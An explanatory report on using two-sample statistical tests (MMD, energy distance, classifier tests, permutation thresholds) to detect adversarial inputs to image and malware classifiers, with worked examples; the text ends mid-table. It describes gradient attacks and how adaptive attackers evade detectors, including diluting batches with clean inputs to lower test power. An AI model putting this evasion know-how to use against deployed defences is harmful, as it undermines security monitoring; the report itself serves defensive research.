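# Two-sample tests for detecting adversarial inputs to machine-learning classifiers

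## Adversarial inputs and the two-sample problem

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Since 2017, machine-learning security researchers have used these tests to look for adversarial inputs, which are images, files or recordings that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The defender keeps a set of trusted clean inputs, compares each incoming batch with it, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

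### Adversarial inputs

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns an input *x* to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "truck" or "aeroplane", or an Android app as "malware" or "benign". Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss *L*, which measures how far the output is from the correct label.

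An attacker can use the same machinery in the other direction. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down; an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to push the loss up. In the form that Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, and most others use, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

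where *c* is the correct label, δ is the change to the input and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript *p* says how to measure size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual norms: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 under L∞ lets every colour value in an image move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, so a budget is best taken as a convention that makes attacks comparable.

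An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen. Some attacks look for the smallest δ that changes the class. This matters for detection because such an attack can stop just past the boundary between two classes, whereas one that uses its whole budget may push the input far into the wrong class.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can alter a classifier's output. If each of a linear model's *n* input values moves by ε in the direction its weight favours, the output shifts by ε times *n* times the average magnitude of the weights. The total shift grows with *n* even though no single value moves by more than ε, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In the paper's best-known example, a change about the size of the smallest bit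 in an 8-bit image altered a network's classification of a photograph of a panda.

Five attacks recur in the rest of the report:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes one step: it moves every input value up or down by ε, according to the sign of the loss gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack.
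- The saliency-map attack (JSMA) alters only the few input values with the most leverage over the output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reached their chosen wrong class 97% of the time on handwritten digits while changing about 4% of the values.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that produces a chosen class, by minimising the distance from the original plus a penalty on the class scores. One setting controls how confidently the network then misclassifies the result.
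- AutoAttack runs four different attacks with no settings to tune. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

Some of these attacks are harder to withstand than others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) left FGSM and JSMA out of their evaluations because both are weaker than the Carlini–Wagner attack, so testing a detector only on those two is a weak test.

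### The two-sample problem

The defender holds a reference set of *n* inputs from P, the distribution of clean inputs, and receives a query batch of *m* inputs from some distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that P ≠ Q. If a fraction π of the incoming inputs is adversarial, with distribution A, then Q = (1 − π)P + πA, so Q − P = π(A − P). Halving the adversarial fraction therefore halves the difference that the defender is trying to detect.

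Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, who first used a two-sample test as a detector, argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial and clean inputs must differ in distribution, even though the images look so alike. They reasoned that if adversarial inputs followed the distribution that the classifier had learned, the classifier would get them right. Counting errors makes the argument tighter. The network that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017 misclassified 8.5% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. If an attack on it always succeeds, the images that the network gets wrong have probability 8.5% under P and 100% under A, so P and A must differ (assuming each image has one correct label). But counting those errors requires the correct labels, and a defender who had them would not need the classifier.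 The detector has to use a quantity that depends on the inputs alone, and the argument does not show that any convenient quantity of this kind differs much between P and A.

The vocabulary of testing is easier to see with bread. A shop has weighed thousands of loaves from one baker; they average 800 g, with a standard deviation of 20 g. The shopkeeper suspects that the baker has started to skimp and weighs 25 of today's loaves. Averages of 25 loaves vary less than single loaves do, with a standard deviation of 20/√25 = 4 g. Today's average is 790 g. If the baker has changed nothing, an average that low or lower comes up about 0.6% of the time, and this is the p-value: the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the baker is honest. That would also depend on how many bakers cheat.)

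Before weighing anything, the shopkeeper should choose a rule, such as complaining whenever the p-value is below 0.05. For 25 loaves, this means complaining when the average is more than 6.6 g short. An honest baker will then face a complaint on 5% of days. This 5% is the false-alarm rate α, or Type I error rate. Power is the probability of a complaint when the baker is skimping, and failing to complain in that case is a Type II error. The table gives the approximate power of the shopkeeper's rule at α = 0.05.

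| Loaves weighed | Every loaf 10 g light | One loaf in five 10 g light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 25 | 80% | 13% |
| 100 | over 99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 93% |

The number of loaves corresponds to the batch size *m*, and the share of light loaves to π. If the share of light loaves falls fivefold, the shopkeeper has to weigh about 625 loaves, 25 times as many, to get back to 80% power. In the top row, a baker who shorts every loaf by 10 g passes a five-loaf check seven times in ten, so the absence of an alarm from a small batch is poor evidence that the batch is clean.

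A test's power is meaningful only alongside its false-alarm rate. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that a rule rejecting all incoming data catches every attack but is not a valid test. The normal procedure is to cap the false-alarm rate first and then maximize power under that cap, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) sets out formally.

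A test is consistent if its power rises to 100% as the samples grow. The shopkeeper's test is consistent against a baker who makes the loaves lighter on average. It is useless at any sample size against a baker who makes half of them 30 g too heavy and the other half 30 g too light, because the average stays at 800 g. Tests built on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, can avoid this problem. *Compress Then Test* (2023) notes that, with a suitable kernel and enough data, they can tell any two different distributions apart. However, an attacker may send only thirty inputs, which may not be enough.

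### The detector as a pipeline

A working detector wraps the test in a few practical choices, and each of them requires the defender to have something.

The defender first chooses how to represent the inputs. They can compare raw pixels or features, which are the numbers that the network computes for an input in an inner layer, most often the layer before the output. Comparing pixels requires no access to the classifier, but computing its features requires access to its inner layers. The company running the model has this access, while a customer who receives only labels does not. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the provider run their detector.

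The defender needs a reference set and good grounds for believing that it is clean and resembles ordinary traffic. The null hypothesis is that the reference set and the queries come from the same distribution, so rejecting it shows that the distributions differ but doesn't identify the cause. If the reference photographs were taken in summer and the queries arrive in winter, a powerful test may well reject the null hypothesis even if there is no attacker.

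The defender then computes a statistic that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ. Most detectors of this type have used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from average kernel similarities within and between the samples. Computing the MMD requires a kernel. It also requires a batch of inputs, so the defender has to hold incoming inputs in a queue or sliding window until there are enough.

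The statistic for a clean batch should exceed the threshold with probability at most α. The threshold is usually set with a permutation test, which reshuffles the pooled inputs many times and recomputes the statistic each time. This takes computing time but requires no examples of attacks, which is much of the method's appeal. Gao and colleagues define the detection problem so that the defender has no prior knowledge of the attacker's method. The guarantee only limits false alarms on clean batches, and the test's power still depends on what the attacker does.

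An alarm is useful only if the defender has a plan for the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing traffic from the source, switching on a more resource-intensive defence or passing the traffic to a human. Gao and colleagues would instead screen data before a model trains on it, when nobody is waiting for an answer and batches can be far larger.

A single-input detector accepts or rejects each input on its own, often with a second neural network that has learned to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. It can stop an input before the classifier's answer goes out. A batch test can't do this, and Grosse and colleagues liken it to an intrusion detection system that reveals malicious activity without identifying the inputs involved. However, a batch test may detect a shift across a hundred images that is too faint to notice in one. It also has an explicit false-alarm rate, which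 Zhou and colleagues find missing from several prominent single-input detectors. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites research showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as building a defence against them, and concludes that detection is not an easy solution. Zhou and colleagues take that result to apply to inputs in isolation, and propose running the batch test as a monitor alongside single-input detectors. Their reading seems fair, but an attacker who needs only one success gives a batch test very little evidence to combine.

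### What the attacker knows

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaluated each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge, and later work has largely followed them.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. To test this case, the evaluator runs a strong attack on the undefended classifier and checks whether the detector catches the resulting inputs. Any serious detector should pass this test. The term "white-box" causes confusion here because it normally describes access to the classifier. PGD requires the classifier's gradients, but an attacker who runs it without knowing about the detector still has zero knowledge.

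An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data and craft inputs that defeat it. Those inputs may also defeat the real detector, because adversarial inputs made for one model often mislead another, a property called transferability.

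An attacker with perfect knowledge, the strongest kind of adaptive attacker, has the detector and its parameters and optimises each input to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The difficult part is writing a loss function that combines both aims and that gradient descent can minimise. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss often made a defence look much more robust than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack was badly built.

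An attacker with "perfect knowledge" of a batch test may have the reference set, the features, the kernel and α, but still not know which other people's inputs will share the batch or which random permutations the test will use. However, an attacker who can spread a few adversarial inputs among many clean ones lowers π, and therefore the test's power, without optimising anything. A figure for how well a batch test resists adaptive attackers therefore means little without *m* and π.

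NIST wants new defences to be tested against strong adaptive attacks, because the field has repeatedly published defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. Attackers outside the laboratory can be much less sophisticated. NIST cites a case, reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which a commercial detector for phishing pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. Results against attackers who are unaware of the defence therefore have some practical value. However, only about 2% of the samples were adversarial, even among those the detector had already marked as uncertain.

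## The statistics that measure the difference

The shopkeeper's test compared only average weights, so it missed the baker who makes half the loaves too heavy and half too light. Comparing the average of another quantity, such as the squared distance from 800 g, would have caught him, because that average is 400 for an honest baker and 1,300 for this one. All the statistics below also compare averages. Each applies a function *f* to every input, averages the results over the reference set and over the query batch, and takes the difference between the two averages. The statistics differ in which functions are allowed and how *f* is chosen from them.

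### Maximum mean discrepancy

The MMD takes the function with the largest gap. For a class F of allowed functions,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}f(y)\big)$$

F has to be rich enough to separate different distributions, but restrictive enough that the gap in the samples settles near the true gap. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference on the method, starts from the known result that P and Q are equal exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. A defender who knew P and Q in full could therefore let F be all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1. This choice fails with samples, because if the reference images and the queries have no image in common, some function in F equals 1 on every reference image and −1 on every query. The gap is then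 always 2, whether or not there is an attack.

A kernel provides such a class. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), scores two identical inputs at 1 and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If one input *z* stays fixed, k(z, ·) is a bump centred on *z*, and weighted sums of bumps give a large family of smooth functions. The kernel also gives each function a size, or norm:

$$f(t)=\sum_i a_i\,k(z_i,t),\qquad \lVert f\rVert^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(z_i,z_j)$$

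This family and its limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function that jumps from 1 to −1 between two nearby inputs needs large weights of opposite sign, which give it a large norm. The MMD uses only functions with norm at most 1 (the unit ball of the space), which excludes the sharply varying functions that separate any two samples.

The restriction also makes the maximum easy to find. In this space, the value of a function at *x* is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. Averaging over P gives E f(x) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P = E k(x, ·) is the average of the bumps, known as the mean embedding of P. The gap for any *f* is therefore ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among vectors of length at most 1, the one pointing along μ_P − μ_Q gives the largest inner product, and that largest value is the length of μ_P − μ_Q itself. Hence MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and expanding the square gives

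$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are independent draws from P, and *y* and *y′* are independent draws from Q. This form requires no search over functions, only three average similarities: within the clean inputs, within the queries, and between the two. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and cancel.

The difference between P and Q is proportional to the adversarial fraction π, so the squared MMD is proportional to π². If one input in five is adversarial, the squared MMD is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if all of them were.

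The defender doesn't know the expectations and has to estimate them from *n* reference inputs and *m* queries. The unbiased estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. An input always has similarity 1 to itself under a Gaussian kernel, so including those pairs makes each set look more tightly clustered than it is. The biased estimator, which includes them, averages (1/n + 1/m)(1 − κ) when P = Q, where κ is the average similarity of two clean inputs. The unbiased estimator averages zero in that case, so negative values are normal for a clean batch.

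### Four points by hand

Let the reference set be X = {0, 1} and the query batch be Y = {2, 3}, with σ = 1, so that k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The kernel depends only on the distance between two points, and equals 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

- Within X there is one pair, 0 and 1, with similarity 0.607.
- Within Y there is also one pair, 2 and 3, with similarity 0.607.
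- Between the sets there are four pairs. Their similarities are 0.135 (0 and 2), 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.607 (1 and 2) and 0.135 (1 and 3), which average 0.222.

The unbiased estimate of squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. Including each point's similarity to itself raises both within-set averages to 0.803, which gives a biased estimate of 1.16.

The function that attains the maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, is proportional to the average bump over X minus the average bump over Y. Before rescaling, it equals 0.73 at 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3. Its average is 0.58 over X and −0.58 over Y. The difference, 1.16, equals the biased squared MMD.

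When the two sets have the same size, a simpler estimator pairs each *x* with a *y* and leaves out the similarity within each pair. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that this estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is very slightly higher and its value depends on the order of the samples. With four points, the order has a large effect. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives 0.60, while pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives 0.94, for an average of 0.77. Defenders usually have far more reference inputs than queries, so they need the full formula.

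Whether 0.77 is large depends on how the statistic varies when the four points are reshuffled between the sets.

### Characteristic kernels and bandwidth

Some kernels give an MMD of zero for distributions that differ. With k(x, y) = xy, the allowed functions are straight lines through the origin, and the MMD is the difference in means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but it can't separate two distributions with the same mean and variance and different tails. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when P = Q, which means that no two distributions share a mean embedding.

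The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Gretton and colleagues prove this as follows for pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose the MMD is zero. Then μ_P = μ_Q, so every function in the kernel's space has the same average under P and Q. Let *f* be any continuous function and η any positive number. Because the set of possible images is closed and bounded, the Gaussian kernel's space contains a function within η of *f*, so the averages of *f* under P and Q differ by at most 2η. This holds for every η, so the averages are equal. Since they are equal for every continuous *f*, P = Q.

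This guarantee applies to the distributions themselves, not to the thirty images in a queue. Gretton and colleagues give an example that defeats every two-sample test. Suppose we draw m² inputs from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those stored inputs at random. Q differs from P because it can produce only m² different inputs. But more than 60% of the time, a batch of *m* draws from Q contains no repeats, and such a batch looks exactly like *m* fresh draws from P. No test can guarantee a given power at a fixed batch size without an assumption about how Q differs from P.

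The bandwidth σ sets the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar, and so reflects an assumption about that difference. The unbiased estimate for the same four points changes with σ as follows.

| Bandwidth σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated squared MMD | under 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

When σ is very small, every point resembles only itself and all three averages go to 0. When σ is very large, every point resembles every other and all three go to 1. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which would be 1.5 here, and call this a compromise and a heuristic. The median is still a common choice, according to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026). The σ that gives the largest estimate doesn't necessarily give the test the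 most power, because the noise in the estimate also changes with σ.

The kernel's Fourier transform shows more precisely what the bandwidth does. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (2009) proves that a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on x − y is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform covers all frequencies. The Gaussian kernel's transform does, but it gives high frequencies very little weight. If P and Q differ by a ripple of wavelength λ, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ weights the ripple's contribution to the squared MMD by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). This weight is about 0.8 when the wavelength is ten times the bandwidth, and about three billionths when the two are equal. Differences finer than the bandwidth therefore contribute too little to detect in practice, even though the kernel is characteristic.

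That is a problem for detecting adversarial inputs, because an adversarial change is small compared with the distance between two unrelated images, and the median heuristic takes its scale from unrelated images. Suppose each adversarial image lies a tenth of a bandwidth from its original. The kernel value for each such pair is exp(−0.005) = 0.995. By the triangle inequality, the squared MMD is then at most 2 − 2 × 0.995 = 0.01, out of a possible 2, even if the whole batch is adversarial. If one image in five is adversarial, the cap is 0.0004. Whether a test can detect a difference that small depends on how much the estimate varies between clean batches. Later detectors addressed this mainly by applying the kernel to network features instead of pixels.

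### Energy distance

Statisticians arrived at a close relative of the MMD by a different route. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, define the energy distance between P and Q as

$$D(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

The name comes from an analogy with gravitational potential energy, which also depends on the distance between bodies. Provided the average distances are finite, D is never negative and is zero only when P = Q. (In Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, the same expression is the *squared* energy distance, so published figures aren't always comparable.)

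For the four points, the distances between the sets are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. Székely and Rizzo include each point's distance to itself, which is zero, so the average within each set is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The energy distance is 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. Leaving out the zeros, as in the unbiased MMD, would give 2. Székely and Rizzo prefer to keep them because the result is then never negative and is easier to interpret as a distance.

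Grosse and colleagues, who measured both quantities on adversarial inputs, describe the energy distance as a special case of the MMD in which one does not apply any kernel. It is a special case, but it does have a kernel, built from distances. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, choose any fixed point z₀ and define

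$$k(z,z')=\tfrac12\big(\lVert z-z_0\rVert+\lVert z'-z_0\rVert-\lVert z-z'\rVert\big)$$

They then prove that the energy distance is twice the squared MMD with this kernel. For the four points, none of which is negative, setting z₀ = 0 makes the kernel the smaller of its two arguments. Its averages are 0.25 within X, 2.25 within Y and 0.5 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.25 + 2.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, half the energy distance of 3.

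Using the energy distance therefore means choosing a particular kernel. That kernel conveniently has no bandwidth to set, but Sejdinovic and colleagues found that others in the same family can give more powerful tests. One way to vary the kernel is to raise the distances to a power between 0 and 2. Any power strictly below 2 preserves the guarantee. At exactly 2, the expression equals twice the squared distance between the means, so the statistic can't detect any other difference between the distributions.

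Two kernels can also give conflicting results on the same data. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian MMD and the energy distance to compare handwritten digits with altered versions. FGSM at its larger setting raised the MMD from 0.105 to 0.603 and the energy distance from 131 to 214. Subsampling the pixels, which is not an attack, raised the MMD to 2.159 but lowered the energy distance to 103.

Both kernels have a problem in high dimensions. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) studies permutation tests built on either statistic when the inputs have very many coordinates and the samples are small or medium-sized. It proves that such tests can't detect differences beyond the distributions of single coordinates, and that they respond mainly to coordinate means and variances. The squared distance between two images adds up thousands of pixel differences, so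 almost all pairs of images are nearly the same distance apart. Over such a narrow range, any smooth kernel is close to a linear function of squared distance. The linear term carries information only about means, and the next term adds variances, so the tests mostly miss relationships between pixels.

Small perturbations barely change those quantities. If a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random raises its variance by about 1.6% and does not change its mean. The paper addresses this with a test based on L1 distances, which compares the full distribution of each coordinate but still ignores the relationships between coordinates.

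High dimension alone doesn't make a test fail, though. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-activity measurements from healthy and tumour tissue, using samples of only 25 specimens with 12,600 values each. Their MMD test detected the difference in 99% of repetitions, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. This is compatible with the theorem if many individual genes differ in average activity between the two tissues, which seems likely. A strong shift in many coordinates can be detected easily with few samples, but a well-made attack produces a weak shift.

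### The classifier two-sample test

Instead of fixing a kernel in advance, a defender can let a second classifier learn which function separates the two sets. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for two samples of equal size:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every query 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled inputs and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
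3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if this accuracy beats chance by more than luck would explain.

This classifier is separate from the one under attack, and its labels only record which set an input came from. If P = Q, the labels carry no information, so the number of correct predictions among *h* held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For large *h*, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4h), so with 100 held-out inputs and α = 0.05 the threshold is about 58%. Accuracy must be measured on held-out inputs because a flexible network can reach 100% accuracy on its training data by memorising it.

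Suppose the classifier trains on two of the four points, 0 and 3, and puts its boundary at 1.5. It then labels both held-out points, 1 and 2, correctly. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25. A perfect classifier needs at least five held-out inputs to get a p-value below 0.05.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for power. If the true accuracy is ½ + γ, then

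$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{h}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\gamma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has 64% power with 100 held-out inputs at α = 0.05, and needs about 150 to reach 80%. At 55% accuracy it needs over 600. Every input held out for this purpose is one fewer for training, so the defender has to trade a better classifier against a more precise measurement of it.

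The method did well in their experiments. They compared papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference on five pairs of topics, at α = 0.01. A small neural network reached 100% power on every pair, against 88% to 100% for the standard MMD test. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the MMD test was slightly ahead, at 100% against 99.7%. These differences between topics and expressions are much more obvious than those an attacker leaves, so the results show that the method is competitive but not how well it would detect adversarial inputs.

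In another experiment, closer to this problem, they tried to distinguish real photographs from images made by generative networks. All their tests were almost perfect on raw pixels, however good or bad the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. They then compared features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the tests would respond to image content. A defender partly wants sensitivity to faint regular patterns, but a new camera or a change in file compression could set off the same alarm.

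Counting right and wrong answers also ignores how confident the classifier was. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead. The odds that an input came from the query batch, multiplied by *n/m*, equal the likelihood ratio between Q and P at that input. The likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test when both distributions are known, and this version approximates it to the extent that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The factor *n/m* also corrects for unequal sample sizes. Plain accuracy needs more care when the sizes differ. With 950 reference inputs and 50 queries, a classifier that always answers "reference" is right 95% of the time.

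### Older tests and the choice of statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of numbers. For each value *t*, it computes the share of each sample that lies at or below *t*, and its statistic is the largest gap between these shares. On the four points the gap is 1, the maximum, because all of X and none of Y lies below 1.5. The test works well when there is a single number per input. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that the closely related Kuiper test beat both the MMD and their own method at telling two one-dimensional distributions apart. But images have no natural order from low to high. Running the test separately on 3,072 pixel values would ignore how pixels vary together and require a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

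Hotelling's T² test extends the comparison of two means to many dimensions. It scales the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 4.7 million distinct entries. With fewer inputs than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Gretton and colleagues corrected for this problem in a multivariate t-test and tried it on Gaussian samples of 250. The t-test was the best test in low dimensions when the means differed, but it lost most of its power once the dimensions outnumbered the samples. It never detected the difference in the tissue data. Even with unlimited data, it would miss any difference other than a shift in means.

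| Statistic | Main computing cost | Data needed | Differences it detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotelling's T² | Inverting a covariance matrix | More inputs than dimensions | Means only |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Sorting | Modest, but one number per input | Any difference in that number |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Comparing every pair of inputs | Depends on the size of the shift; uses every input | Any in principle; in practice those coarser than the bandwidth |
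| Energy distance | Comparing every pair of inputs | As for the MMD | Any in principle; in high dimensions mainly coordinate means and variances |
| Classifier test | Training a classifier | Enough to train on and hold out | Whatever the classifier can learn |

Comparing every pair is practical at the sizes that matter here, because 1,000 reference inputs and 100 queries make about 600,000 pairs. For very large samples, Gretton and colleagues offer a version of the MMD that uses each input only once. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and it needs almost no memory, so it suits data streams. However, its estimate is noisier. On one pair of topics that Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested, this version had 24% power, compared with 100% for the full MMD.

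Gretton and colleagues therefore recommend the full version when data are scarce and the fast one when they are plentiful. A defender with few queries has scarce data, which also counts against the classifier test. With 50 queries and 50 reference inputs, each split in half, the test would train on 25 queries, and even at 60% accuracy its power would be only about 41%. The MMD and the energy distance need no training data and use the whole batch, so they are the natural starting point for small batches, provided the kernel responds to the kind of change the attack makes.

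## Setting the alarm threshold

The four-point example gave an estimated squared MMD of 0.77. To judge whether that is large, the defender must know what values clean batches produce. The shopkeeper could look this up in a table of the normal distribution, but no such table exists for the MMD, because its distribution for clean batches depends on P, which the defender doesn't know. The permutation test instead computes the threshold from the inputs.

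### The permutation test

The procedure works for any statistic *T* that tends to grow as the two sets move apart. Zhou and colleagues give it in this form for batch detection:

1. Compute *T* for the reference set and the query batch. Call this value T₀.
2. Pool all *n* + *m* inputs and shuffle them.
3. Treat the first *n* as the reference set and the other *m* as the query batch, and compute *T* again.
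4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *R* reshuffled values, and let *b* be the number that are at least as large as T₀.
5. Compute the p-value, and raise an alarm if it is at most α:

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+R}$$

With R reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + R), so a test at α = 0.05 needs at least 19 reshuffles and a test at α = 0.001 needs at least 999. These take little computation for a kernel statistic because the defender computes the similarity of every pair once, and each reshuffle only changes which of the three averages a pair belongs to.

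If the batch is clean, all the inputs are independent draws from P, so every way of splitting them into a set of *n* and a set of *m* is equally likely. T₀, which comes from the real split, is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the R + 1 values, the rest of which come from random splits. The test raises an alarm only if T₀ is among the top α(R + 1) values, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. With 19 reshuffles and α = 0.05, for example, T₀ must be the largest of 20 values, which happens at most one time in 20. Ties count towards *b*, so they can only make an alarm less likely.

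The proof makes no assumption about P, the statistic or the sample size. The guarantee also holds in practice. Zhou and colleagues ran seven detectors at α = 0.05 on clean batches of 50 images, and the detectors flagged between 3% and 6% of the batches.

However, the reshuffling has to be completely random. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that using only balanced reshuffles, in which each new set takes half its members from each old one, causes too many false alarms. Any chance difference between the original sets cancels out in a balanced reshuffle, so the reshuffled values are too small. The full set of permutations avoids this because it forms a mathematical group, meaning that applying one permutation after another always gives a permutation in the same set.

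The calculation must also treat the two sets alike. Tuning a kernel to separate the reference set from the batch being tested inflates T₀ relative to the reshuffled values. Gao and colleagues avoid this by tuning on one part of the data and testing on the rest. Even so, two tests they built from other detectors' features flagged clean images much more than 5% of the time. They attribute this to features that react to any perturbation, but sensitivity alone can't inflate a permutation test's false-alarm rate, because the same features are used to compute every reshuffled value. The calculation probably treated the two sets differently in some way.

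### The added 1

The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling, which is one of the R + 1 equally likely arrangements. It is tempting to leave it out and report b/R, which is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many reshuffles would give. But Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that a test using this estimate has a true false-alarm rate of

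$$\frac{\lfloor R\alpha\rfloor+1}{R+1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula gives these rates:

| Reshuffles | True rate when α = 5% | True rate when α = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.2% |

At α = 5% and 1,000 reshuffles, the error hardly matters. At α = 0.1%, a level that might suit a defender who tests many batches a day, it doubles the false-alarm rate. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics in which testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshuffles each gives a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 of them, even if no gene differs between the groups. Those 30 stay significant after any correction for the number of tests, because the correction leaves a p-value of zero unchanged. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues published also omits the 1, but it simulates its comparison values in a different way, described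 below.

Carlini and Wagner seem to state the permutation test's rejection rule backwards. They call the observed MMD *a* and a reshuffled one *b*, and write "If a < b then reject the null hypothesis". But a reshuffled value larger than the observed one is evidence *for* the null hypothesis, and the standard test rejects when few reshuffled values are that large. Their p-value is the fraction of reshuffles in which a < b, which is the usual definition without the added 1, and they correctly read p > 0.05 as a failure to detect the attack. The mistake therefore seems to be only in the wording and shouldn't affect their results.

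For the four points, swapping the two sets doesn't change the MMD, so there are only three distinct splits.

| Split | Estimated squared MMD |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (observed) | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
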